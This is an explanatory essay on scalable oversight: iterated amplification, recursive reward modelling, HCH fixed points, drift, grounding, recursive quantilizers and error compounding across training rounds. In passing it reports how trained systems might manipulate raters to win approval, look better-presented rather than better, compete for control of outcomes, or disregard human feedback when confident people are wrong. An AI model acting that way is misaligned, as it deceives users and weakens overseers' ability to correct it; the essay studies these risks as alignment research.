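# Grounding and drift in iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

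## How the two training loops work

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably perform or judge by themselves. In each round of training, a person works with help from the current version of the system, and the next version learns from that person's decisions. The main papers on the two methods date from 2018, with iterated amplification coming from OpenAI and recursive reward modelling from DeepMind. Both methods belong to scalable oversight research, which *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes as asking how to supervise models that may become more capable than people.

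The system helps supervise its own successors, so supervision can grow stronger as the system does, but an error in one version can also end up in the training data of the next.

### Tasks that people cannot judge alone

A machine-learning model needs a training signal, meaning a label, score or example that marks one output as better than another. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A computer program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge whether a car drives well. Neither source works for tasks such as designing a city's transit system, setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. Nobody can tell at a glance which of two transit designs is better, and waiting to see how each performs would take about ten years per data point.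 Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale".

For a task like this, developers usually rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want, such as user satisfaction ratings. A system that optimizes hard for high ratings may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into scoring it well, and the ratings then stop tracking the benefit they were meant to measure.

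People may also be unable to judge an outcome for more ordinary reasons. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, mention outcomes that are too technical (machine code), too complex (a corporate network), too high-dimensional (the internal activations of a neural network) or too slow to appear (the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem). People already struggle with much smaller tasks. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 paid raters judge 3,957 items of the kind that AI oversight involves, such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Working without help and voting in groups of three, the raters were right on 62.5% of items. Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, was right on 65.3%. People therefore judged these items no better than the model, but the figures do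 not describe oversight in general, because Shi and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a human expert, $H$, works on a question with the help of several copies of the model being trained, $X$, which can answer smaller questions. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team of $H$ and these copies.

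In the transit example, $H$ cannot say outright which design is better, so $H$ asks one copy of $X$ to compare how useful the two designs are, another to compare their total costs, and another to look for risks. $H$ reads the replies, decides how much each should count, and writes a final answer. This is the amplification step, and the team is slower than $X$ alone but gives better answers. In the distillation step, $X$ learns to predict the team's final answer from the question alone, using ordinary supervised learning. Copies of the improved $X$ then join $H$ for the next round.

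At first $X$ answers at random, but $H$ can answer some easy questions without help, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. Once $X$ can answer easy questions, $H$ can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into easy parts, and $X$ learns those answers too.

A little arithmetic shows how fast this could compound. Suppose $H$ always asks $b$ subquestions and $X$ learns every answer perfectly. After one round $X$ matches a single unaided human. After two rounds it matches a human with $b$ helpers, each worth one human, which makes $1 + b$ people. After $n$ rounds the total is

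$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^{n-1} = \frac{b^n - 1}{b - 1}.$$

With five subquestions and four rounds, $X$ already stands in for 156 people. This is what Christiano and colleagues mean when they say that the finished model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$. Nobody has to assemble the team, because each round splits a question only one level down. The finished model also need not reason as $H$ did. Training rewards it only for matching the team's answer, so it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

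Having a real person split up every training question would cost too much, so Christiano and colleagues add a second model, $H'$, which imitates the person. Four processes then run side by side:

1. The real $H$ answers a sample of questions with help from $X$, and the system stores a transcript $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_b, A_b, A)$ of the question, each subquestion with its answer, and the final answer.
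2. $H'$ trains on the transcripts to predict what $H$ does at each point, which means both the next subquestion and the final answer.
3. $H'$ takes the person's place, and the resulting team, $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, produces question-and-answer pairs in bulk.
4. $X$ trains on those pairs.

The saving comes from $H'$ having a narrower job than $X$. It only has to learn to split questions and combine answers, not to solve whole tasks. In the 2018 toy tests, between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to $H$ per task replaced tens of millions of labelled answers. But $H'$ has to keep training for as long as $X$ does, because $H$ will respond differently as the subanswers change. $X$ therefore learns from a model of the person, and fresh human judgement reaches it only through the transcripts. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the model itself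 can also fill the human's role for some fraction of the questions, more often where it is confident, which reduces the person's involvement further.

According to *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), a long explainer to which Christiano added comments, a round is worth running only when $a > d$, where $a$ is the ability a system gains from amplification and $d$ is the ability it loses in distillation. Christiano and colleagues think the requirement on the amplification side is modest. Ten copies of $X$ that together do 10% better than one copy still give a useful signal. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike human colleagues, they have no rival interests or office politics. The method does need a person who knows how to split the question in a way that helps. It also needs a set of training questions broad enough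 to include the subquestions that come up along the way, since $X$ will otherwise be giving advice on matters it never trained on.

Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that the objective in this procedure is implicit in how $H$ coordinates the copies. No one checks an answer against a score. When $H$ decides that two years of construction noise matter less than a cheaper ticket, $H$ is making a value judgement, and $X$ learns it in the same way and from the same data as facts about construction costs. They present this as the aim of the method, since the alternative is to write down a goal in advance and train a capable system to maximise it. It also means that the loop has no independent way to tell a good value judgement from a bad one.

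Researchers still split tasks to help people supervise them. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which cites iterated amplification as an inspiration, breaks a complex task into a tree of small ones and asks a non-expert user only to select or rank options at each point. The preferences accumulate across the tree, so the user can supervise the task without understanding all of it.

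### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries different behaviours and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. For most real tasks, nobody can write the reward as a formula. Reward modelling instead trains a model to predict a user's feedback on what the agent does, and trains the agent to score well with that reward model. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it.

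The recursive version repeats the procedure with help from agents already trained. The user first trains agent $A_1$ with unaided feedback, on a task simple enough to judge alone. $A_1$ then helps the user judge the behaviour of a more capable agent, $A_2$, and this assisted feedback trains the reward model for $A_2$. In general, $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate $A_k$. It might summarise a large body of data, supply missing background, interpret what is going on inside $A_k$, or solve a subproblem that the user has split off.

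Leike and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes fantasy novels. To reward it directly, the user would have to read a whole novel for every piece of feedback. So the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them or judge whether an assistant had done them well. The user can then score the novel much faster using the assistants' reports, but the score depends on how accurate those reports are. If the plot summariser often hides contradictions, the user will reward novels that contain them, and training won't discourage the agent from writing them.

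The proposal rests on two stated assumptions. The first is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues support this by noting that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning handles fuzzy concepts well given enough labelled data. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where an answer is as hard to check as to find. Evaluation becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation, since checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

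They also support the claim about evaluation with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. Plain reward modelling resembles such problems, which logicians write as $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$: the agent has to find some behaviour $x$ that passes the user's check $\varphi$. Adding an assistant gives $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x, y)$, where $A_2$ proposes $x$ and $A_1$ answers with some assistance $y$. Each further level of recursion adds another alternation, and a finite number of alternations is enough to express nearly any statement mathematicians care about. The analogy makes a good case that the method could reach hard problems, but it rests on the assumption that the user carries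 out the final check $\varphi$ correctly.

Shi and colleagues gave some of their raters help from an AI model. Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers with reasons, while Google's Gemini divided the item into subtasks and filled in the parts it was sure of. The raters' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's help and to 64.5% with Gemini's. On the items that the model got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell much further, from 36.7% to 20.6% with Sonnet and from 36.2% to 21.8% with Gemini. The comparison is observational, so it cannot establish that the help caused the drop, and Gemini often filled in nearly every subtask, leaving the raters little to do except approve. Still, a training loop depends on people catching the model's errors on exactly those items. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in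 other models' work, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

The user must also divide up the evaluation so that the parts cover everything that matters, because the new agent may change any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Leike and colleagues hope that recursion can help with this too, with one agent proposing a division and another pointing out what it omits.

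Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of supervised or imitation learning. In Hubinger's account of the correspondence, the user with help from $A_{k-1}$ is the amplified team, and training $A_k$ on a reward learned from that team's feedback is the distillation step. In iterated amplification, the model $X$ is trained to give the answer the team would have given, whereas $A_k$ is trained to produce whatever the team will rate highly, which may be something no person would have thought of. Leike and colleagues expect imitation of expert reasoning to give systems that are easier to interpret and trust, though perhaps weaker. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications of their own method to use a learned reward, so the distinction between the two methods is not strict.

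As $k$ grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. With the novel, the user may begin by correcting summaries line by line and end by giving a general verdict based on reports from agents that were themselves trained using reports from earlier agents. Leike and colleagues describe the user's feedback as increasingly leveraged and coarse, with automated systems filling in more of the details once the user trusts them. They leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. They suggest that if someone could bound this accumulation, an argument for the safety of the whole hierarchy could work like a proof by induction, going from each agent to the next.

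### The same loop with a scoreboard

Both methods closely resemble a family of algorithms that had already worked very well on board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A fast neural network, the apprentice, suggests moves. A slow search program, the expert, uses those suggestions to explore many continuations and find better moves. The apprentice trains to imitate the expert's choices, its improved suggestions make the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. Researchers now apply the same scheme to language models. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes an expert that improves decisions at individual states and an apprentice that generalises them.

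AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has the same structure, and its training formula shows where the resemblance to iterated amplification ends. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a network that looks at a position and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an expected result $v$. A search guided by the network yields improved probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules give the actual result $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training minimises

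$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The last term only keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ from growing too large. The middle term moves the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. This is distillation, the same kind of step as training $X$ to predict $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. The term $(z - v)^2$ has no counterpart in iterated amplification. It compares the network's predicted result with the game's actual result, which the network does not determine. Starting from random play, the program surpassed Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training.

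Christiano and colleagues say the key difference between their method and expert iteration is that theirs lacks an external objective. In expert iteration, a fixed rule does the scoring. This contrast does not depend on self-play, since expert iteration also works on single-player games, as Christiano notes in a comment on the 2020 explainer.

A reader made the same point in the comments on Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a post on AlphaZero's predecessor. Somebody eventually wins a game of Go, the reader observed, and this keeps the network from departing from reality altogether. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. Even a game between two players making random moves has a winner, whereas a chain of bad answers to subquestions about a transit system ends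 in another answer that somebody still has to judge.

### Fixed points, HCH, drift and grounding

A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged. AlphaGo Zero approaches one when further search no longer alters the moves its network would suggest. For iterated amplification the condition is

$$X = \text{Amplify}^H(X),$$

which means that $X$ already gives, to every question, the answer that $H$ would give after consulting $X$. Another round of perfect training would then produce the same model. Nothing in the equation mentions truth or good values, and more than one $X$ may satisfy it.

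Christiano calls the intended solution HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is an idealised tree of people in which a human receives a question and may pass parts of it to copies of the same human, who may do the same with smaller parts, until the parts are simple enough to answer directly. If everyone forwards the question unchanged, the tree never produces an answer, so the people in it need a sensible policy for making questions smaller. Hubinger calls HCH the limit of iterated amplification by imitation, but notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Real systems can only approximate it. Whether HCH would give good answers depends on the people in the tree and how they behave.

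Recursive reward modelling also has a limiting tree, though it is harder to picture. Each level contains a human and a model that has learned to maximise the reward inferred from the assisted human at the level below. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether that tree would be aligned with human aims, because the models in it could pursue goals of their own.

Drift is change in a system's behaviour or values over successive rounds, away from what its overseers intended. Suppose $X$ slightly understates how much a bus route matters to people without cars. $H$ relies on this subanswer and gives that group a little less weight, the next $X$ learns the new weighting, and later comparisons start from it. Every step may look reasonable to the person taking it. Drift can also stop at a fixed point that nobody wanted, where the loop's stability makes the result harder for overseers to correct.

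Grounding is whatever ties the training signal to something outside the model's own outputs, such as the result of the game in chess. The two loops could be grounded in measured outcomes, fresh human judgement or fixed human data, and the original proposals contain some of each. Leike and colleagues say that downstream results in the real world could inform feedback on how the user divides up an evaluation. In the toy tests of iterated amplification, $H$ could ask some basic questions and get the correct answers directly from the data, without going through $X$. Transcripts of the real $H$ also provide grounding, as long as someone keeps collecting them and $H$ still exercises independent judgement.

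Any loop built this way raises three questions: where it ends up if it runs for long enough, what keeps it close to the intentions of the people who started it, and whether anyone can bring it back once it has drifted.

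## What the loop settles on

Where a training loop ends up depends on what each round does to the answers it starts from. The simplest model sorts answers into right and wrong. Suppose each round repairs a wrong answer with probability $f$ and breaks a right one with probability $b$. If $p_k$ is the share of right answers in round $k$, then

$$p_{k+1} = p_k(1-b) + (1-p_k)f = f + (1-f-b)\,p_k.$$

The share stops changing when repairs and breakages cancel out, which happens at

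$$p^* = \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

Each round multiplies the distance from $p^*$ by $1-f-b$. If $0 < f+b \le 1$, accuracy moves steadily towards $p^*$ from any starting point.

If $f = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, the limit is 80%. A system that gets 60 questions out of 100 right will, on average, repair 8 of its 40 wrong answers and break 3 of its 60 right ones, so it rises to 65%, and a round later to about 69%. A system that starts with 90 right will, on average, repair 2 of its 10 wrong answers and break 4.5 of its 90 right ones, so it falls to 87.5%, and a round later to about 86%. After ten rounds, the first system has risen to roughly 79% and the second has fallen to roughly 81%.

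Only the ratio of $f$ to $b$ affects the limit. Dividing both by ten leaves the limit at 80%, though the loop takes about ten times as long to get there. Halving $b$ alone raises the limit to 89%. A good first round is therefore weak evidence about the last one. The 60% system gains five points in its first round but never passes 80%.

### Distilling a chain of refinements

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, applied this model to a loop with no human in it. They gave a language model a competition mathematics problem, then gave it the same problem again with its own full solution, labelled only "a previous attempt", and asked it to solve the problem independently. They repeated this for ten refinements, passing on only the latest solution each time. They also trained the model, without an answer key, to reach the later solutions sooner. They call the result an amplify-then-distill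 loop and cite both expert iteration and iterated amplification as precedents.

The training uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. To improve first attempts, the teacher reads the solution $a_1$, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions from the question alone. To improve refinement, the teacher reads the next solution, $a_2$, while the student reads only $a_1$. In both cases the student learns to behave as if it had already written the next solution.

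Wu and colleagues proved what this does in an idealised case, where each round matches its target exactly. Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of the original model's first solutions, and let $T$ be the effect of one refinement by that model, so that its $k$-th attempt has the distribution $\mu_0 T^{k-1}$. After $n$ rounds of training, the first attempt and the refinement step become

$$\mu_n = \mu_0 T^n, \qquad K_n = T^{n+1}.$$

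After $n$ rounds, the trained model's $k$-th attempt matches the original model's $(n+1)k$-th. After three rounds, for example, its first attempt matches the original's fourth, and its second matches the original's eighth. Adding a training term that also teaches the first attempt from $a_2$ makes the equivalent number of attempts grow with the square of $n$.

If the influence of the starting solution fades after enough refinements, exactly one distribution satisfies $\pi_\infty = \pi_\infty T$, and training converges to it. The original model's refinement step determines this limit. In the idealised case, distillation brings the model closer to the limit but cannot change it, so distillation improves the first attempt exactly when refinement would, that is, when $f(1-p_1) > b\,p_1$. For the 90% system above, distillation would make the decline permanent.

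Real training only approximates the idealised case, in which training the refinement step alone leaves first attempts unchanged. When Wu and colleagues trained only the refinement step of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, its first-attempt accuracy on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 65.0% to 69.4%. They attribute the rise partly to first attempts and refinement sharing the same parameters.

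They also measured $f$ and $b$ for Qwen3-4B without extra training, averaging over the 2026 AIME and the 2026 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. The model's first attempts were right 53.8% of the time. Changing the material in the prompt changed both rates:

| Material given at each refinement | Repair rate | Break rate | Predicted limit | Accuracy after ten refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full previous solution, presented neutrally | 3.8% | 2.0% | 65.4% | 63.6% |
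| Full previous solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 2.1% | 1.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| Previous final answer only | 7.0% | 4.0% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| A solution to a different problem | 14.4% | 13.8% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

The irrelevant solution led to by far the most repairs but almost as many breakages, and the model ended up below its starting accuracy. In all four conditions, the predicted limit is within two points of the observed accuracy. Part of that agreement is arithmetic, since repairs and breakages must be equal whenever accuracy stops changing, whatever the reason. The formula is less accurate about how quickly the model improves. At the measured rates for the neutral prompt, it predicts about 59% after ten refinements, but the model reached 63.6%. This is probably because problems differ in difficulty and the model repairs the easy ones in the first few steps. Constant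 rates are a simplification, so a limit calculated from them is only a rough guide.

Across five competitions and three model sizes, training raised first-attempt accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Training and refinement together raised accuracy by 13.9 points. The smallest model's first attempts after training (42.0%) were more accurate than its eleventh attempts before training (39.7%).

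The same model can settle on different answers under a different update rule. Several methods for training without an answer key sample many solutions and reward the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, these methods push it towards being wrong every time. Wu and colleagues looked at six AIME problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong. Across the six, 5.7% of its individual answers were correct. After training on majority agreement with a method called TTRL, 5.0% were correct, and the majority was still wrong on all six. After training on refinements, 12.8% were correct, and the majority was right on two. Six problems are very few, but the results fit the theory that majority training strengthens whatever answer is already most common, while refinement can replace it.

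Another of the problems is to find the expected length of the red-ended piece of a unit stick after five random splits. The right answer is 63/256. In eleven independent attempts, the untrained model gave 1/10 three times and 63/256 twice, so a vote picks the wrong answer. A chain of refinements reached the right answer at the eleventh attempt before training and at the second afterwards.

Competition problems have known answers, so Wu and colleagues could count repairs and breakages afterwards. Nobody can do this for the transit designs that iterated amplification was meant to handle. The loop still has values of $f$ and $b$ for these designs, and perhaps a limit, but its overseers cannot calculate that limit. They can directly check only whether the system's answers are consistent with each other.

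### Why consistency is not enough

The fixed-point equation for iterated amplification, $X = \text{Amplify}^H(X)$, also requires only that $X$ be consistent with itself. For some questions, any answer meets this requirement. Suppose someone asks HCH, "What will HCH answer to this very question?" The human $H$ can only find out by asking $X$, and so repeats whatever $X$ replies. If $X$ replies "seven", $H$ answers "seven" and the equation holds, as it would for any other reply. Training would preserve whichever answer $X$ gave first.

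Other questions have no consistent answer. If the question is whether HCH will answer "no" to this same question, an honest $H$ who hears "no" from $X$ must say "yes", and the next $H$, hearing "yes", must say "no". The loop alternates forever. More generally, if people always respond in the same way to the same messages, and only finitely many messages are possible, then only finitely many versions of $X$ are possible. Repeated rounds must eventually enter a cycle, but the cycle may contain several versions. Training each round on a random mix of earlier versions can damp the alternation, so that $X$ settles on answering "yes" and "no" equally often, which is stable but does not answer the question.

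The structure of these examples can also appear in questions that matter. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a reader posting as cousin_it suggested that HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the person reading it into giving the same answer. It might also combine an irrational belief with the claim that nobody can communicate the proof. In a transit example, $X$ replies that rail is better than buses for reasons too long to explain, $H$ trusts $X$ and passes this on, and the next $X$ learns both the conclusion and the excuse for not defending it. Christiano agreed that specifying $H$ does not determine a single HCH when questions can lead back to themselves. Christiano added that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and no method should be expected to find the right one automatically.

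Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has similarly argued that an infinite HCH might be malign simply because it is some strange fixed point of people consulting HCH. Demski wants consistency that comes from sufficiently human-like deliberation, and suggests two ways to get closer to it.

The first is a recursion budget. Every question comes with a number, every subquestion gets a smaller number, and a person whose number is zero has to answer without help. The people at the bottom of the tree then depend on nobody, the people one level up depend only on them, and so on to the top, so fixing $H$ fixes the whole tree. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes how to divide a budget. $H$ limits how much of the remaining budget each subquestion may use. The reply includes the amount actually used, and the system deducts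 only that. With a budget of 100, $H$ could allow 60 for a cost comparison, learn that it used 35, and have 65 left for everything else.

The second remedy is random stopping, where each subquestion has some chance $s$ of going to a person who must answer alone. The question about HCH's own answer then gets a definite reply, since the chain of people asking each other eventually ends with someone who says "I don't know", and everyone above repeats it. In a branching tree, the chance has to be fairly high. If every assisted person asks five subquestions, an average of $5(1-s)$ go to people who will ask more. The tree is certain to end only if this average is at most one, so $s$ must be at least 80%.

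Demski notes that finite trees are also closer to what careful iterated amplification would produce, since each round adds only one more level of consultation. The strange solutions arise mainly in the idealized infinite tree, or when training lets $X$ answer questions before it has learned to answer the subquestions they depend on.

A budget makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. Suppose $H$ receives the sum $48 + 48$ and asks for $2 \times 48$, and the next person turns this back into $48 + 48$. If the last person in the chain has no budget left and guesses 90, everyone above reports 90. A larger budget only adds people to the chain. The extra depth helps only if $H$ makes each question easier, which a budget cannot guarantee.

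### Trees of people and trees of models

The limit also depends on how the model learns from the amplified human. Hubinger compares three training signals by unrolling each loop over time into a tree, with the newest models at the top and the oldest at the bottom.

With imitation, the tree is HCH and contains only people. They might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, but whoever runs the system can choose and instruct them. In the limit, there is no other source of optimisation.

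Hubinger's second case trains the model $M$ to maximise the approval of a human who has help from $M$. In the limit, this produces a tree in which each model maximises the approval of a person, who consults an older model that maximises the approval of another person, and so on. Predicting what the tree does requires predicting what many different models will do to win approval. A transit plan that wins approval may be better than what people would have written, or it may only be better presented. If it is only better presented and its faults take years to appear, the whole tree will look more capable than it is. Hubinger points out that this setup can recover HCH if the human decides on an answer before looking at the model's, then scores the model by how close it came. This removes the incentive to persuade, but also the chance of getting an idea that the human could not have produced.

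Recursive reward modelling has the same alternating tree, with a learned reward in place of approval. Because a learned reward can cover a long series of actions rather than a single answer, these models can learn strategies whose benefits come only later. This also creates a risk that Hubinger does not find in the imitation tree: models that assign different values to the final result may compete for control over it. The limit is also harder to describe, because nobody knows exactly what even one level of reward modelling converges to.

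The update rule can change what the loop settles on even when the model, the people and the data stay the same. Hubinger discusses training a model both to imitate the amplified human and to earn a reward in some environment. If the developer gradually fades out the reward, the limit is HCH. If the developer fades out the imitation instead, the limit is whatever behaviour earns the most reward in that environment.

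The limit also depends on how many questions $H$ may ask. If $H$ can put only one question to one copy of $X$, each person in the limit has one helper, who has one helper, and the tree becomes a chain. Four rounds then give a team of four people, compared with 156 if $H$ can ask five subquestions. A chain can revise a piece of work many times, as happened with the solutions in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but it cannot send the costs, risks and benefits of a transit design to separate helpers and combine their replies. If the amplification step gives $X$ more facts instead of more helpers, the limit need not resemble HCH.

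### Recursive quantilizers

In all these trees, people remain part of the step that repeats. Demski has proposed a loop in which the system can also take over deciding what counts as a good answer and how far to trust that decision. The loop uses quantilizers, which optimise only mildly. A quantilizer needs a value function $V$, which ranks options, and a safe distribution $S$, from which a random option is unlikely to be catastrophic. It picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of $S$, as ranked by $V$. If a share $c$ of the options in $S$ is catastrophic, the chance of picking one is at most $c/q$, even if all of them rank in the top fraction. With $c$ at 0.1% and $q$ at 10%, the chance is at most 1%.

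This protection is useful when nobody fully trusts $V$, but someone still has to supply $V$ and $S$. Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) assumes that people cannot specify either of them perfectly. Teachers make mistakes, and the word "weird" may mean "unusual" or "bad" depending on who uses it. If a system tries to learn what people value, someone has to specify how it should learn, and the same difficulty returns one level up. Demski proposes learning every level with the same machinery.

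In the first version, the quantilizer selects packages, each containing an answer to the user's actual problem, a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for how hard to optimise. To produce a new package, the quantilizer draws three existing ones and takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the setting from the third. The process settles when it reaches a stationary distribution, where combining packages drawn from it in this way yields the same distribution.

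Demski expects "lots of crazy fixed points" here, so stability alone is not enough to select a good one. The selection has to come from the initial distribution of packages. In an ordinary chain with several possible end states, mixing two starting points mixes the results in the same proportion. This no longer holds when several packages are combined at once. Demski compares it to flipping a coin twice and reporting 1 only if the flips differ. A coin that always lands on 0 or always lands on 1 gives 0, but a fair coin, which is an equal mix of the two, gives 1 half the time. Designers therefore cannot test starting packages one at a time and add up the outcomes.

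This version was also weak at the start of the process. Harmful initial packages could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear from later rounds, leaving people who gave feedback on the final distribution with nothing to object to. People could remove such packages from the initial distribution by hand, but the system would not learn any general lesson from this.

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) replaces the packages with question-answering systems, which can also say how to judge other question-answering systems. People supply an initial value function $V_H$ and an initial safe distribution $S_H$ over such systems. The first round of selection uses both:

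$$D_1 = Q(V_H, S_H).$$

Here $Q$ is quantilization with a fixed setting, and $D_1$ is the resulting distribution of systems. For each later round, the procedure draws two systems, $A$ and $B$, independently from $D_n$. It asks $A$ for a value function and $B$ for a safe distribution over systems, and quantilizes again:

$$D_{n+1} = Q(V_A, S_B), \qquad A, B \sim D_n.$$

The process ends when a further round changes nothing ($D_{n+1} = D_n$). $A$ and $B$ are drawn independently, so no system judges itself, and a judge may detect a mistake that the system under review would miss.

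The ideal version assumes unlimited computing power. A practical version replaces amplification with quantilization, which it alternates with distillation. After each round, a model learns a fast approximation of $D_n$, and the next round draws $A$ and $B$ from that approximation. Demski expects the practical version to reach the intended equilibrium if every distillation is perfect.

People influence the result through the data behind $V_H$. This includes ordinary questions and answers, systems whose code people have marked as acceptable or bad, and records of systems at work with individual steps marked as bad. If someone sees a stupid behaviour and adds feedback against it, the first round excludes systems that behave that way. People can also mark down systems that fail to penalise the behaviour in others, and systems that fail to penalise that failure. Only the first round has to take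 this feedback literally. The equilibrium depends on that literal reading and on a more careful one by later judges, who can conclude that a piece of feedback was a slip or that the user's judgement is worse at certain times of day.

### With and without a human at every step

The main advantage of recursive quantilization over iterated amplification is that it isn't limited by human skill at dividing up problems. In HCH, people make every decision about how to use their helpers. Under recursive quantilization, they can point out faults in human deliberation, and the system can search for a better method. If people still judge HCH to be the right way to reason, the process should end up approximating HCH.

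Demski doubts that the same improvements could simply be given as advice to the person in HCH, as some readers suggested. To stay safe, the people in the tree must follow restrictions, such as never simulating an unrestricted search over a large space of hypotheses, and nobody has yet written the full list. A safe HCH also uses only steps that a person can understand. A model trained on huge amounts of text may rely on concepts that no person has, and HCH could not use them. Recursive quantilization might be able to, because it can train its systems on similar amounts of data, but its safety rules could end up forbidding such concepts too. Demski argues that in that case no reasoning that people would approve of, even after many rounds of improvement, could accept those concepts, so no robustly aligned method could use them either. This argument holds only if the rounds improve on human judgement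 in ways that people would endorse.

The design removes the person who reads the replies and makes the final decision in each round. Demski accepts that this person may make iterated amplification safer and easier to correct. Without one, the system itself interprets human feedback, and a partly trained system may disregard that feedback on important matters when it is confident that people are wrong. Demski would therefore restart training often in the early stages, with all the feedback included. Demski also warns that the bound $c/q$ covers only one round, so the risk can grow over successive rounds.

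The design also lacks some features that a good model of deliberation might need. Each round rebuilds its account of good reasoning from the previous round's principles, and nothing guarantees that successive accounts will be consistent. Each selection yields a single system, which makes it awkward to represent a group of experts who each understand part of a problem. By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suspects that quantilizers may be the wrong starting point, but he does not reject the aim of learning at every level.

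A commenter summarising the post for a newsletter questioned that aim as well. The commenter thought people could say whether a plan is good, and perhaps whether a way of judging plans is good, but found it hard to see what feedback they could give six levels up. The commenter also argued that a simple training scheme might produce a system that interprets people carefully at every level, much as human brains apply the same habits of thought to many kinds of problem. Demski replied that the system should be able to use feedback at any level without needing it at every level, because it could generalise from the lower ones. If people fail at level six only because they cannot keep so many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had feedback from people with better working memories. But Demski also saw that the system could extrapolate people's confusion instead, since that confusion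 is the most obvious pattern in their judgements at high levels.

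## How mistakes pass from one round to the next

HCH and the other trees in the last section assume that every round of training works perfectly. A real model makes some mistakes in learning its team's answers, and the next team relies on that model. In iterated amplification, an answer can go wrong in three ways. A copying error happens in distillation, when the amplified team answers correctly but $X$ learns the answer badly. A splitting error is a mistake by $H$, such as asking unhelpful subquestions or combining good subanswers badly. An inherited error happens when $H$ splits the question well but $X$ gives a wrong subanswer, and it always starts as a copying or splitting error further down the tree.

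### Counting errors in a tree

Errors are easy to count in one of the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018. A permutation $\sigma$ shuffles 64 items, and the task is to find $\sigma^k(x)$, the position of item $x$ after $k$ shuffles. To find $\sigma^{32}(x)$, $H$ first asks for $y = \sigma^{16}(x)$ and then for $\sigma^{16}(y)$. Each of those answers depends on two questions about $\sigma^8$, and so on down to $\sigma^2$, which $H$ can find by looking up $\sigma$ twice.

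The whole tree contains $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ answers that $X$ has to learn. Suppose that distillation spoils 1% of otherwise correct answers. $X$ is then right at one level only if both subanswers from the level below were right and it also copied the result correctly. If $a_n$ is its accuracy at level $n$,

$$a_1 = 0.99, \qquad a_{n+1} = 0.99\,a_n^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a_n = 0.99^{\,2^n - 1}.$$

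Accuracy falls from 99% at the first level to 97%, 93% and 86% at the next three, and to $0.99^{31}$, or about 73%, at the fifth. At the tenth level it is practically zero. For 99% of answers to be right at that level, $X$ could spoil only about one answer in 100,000.

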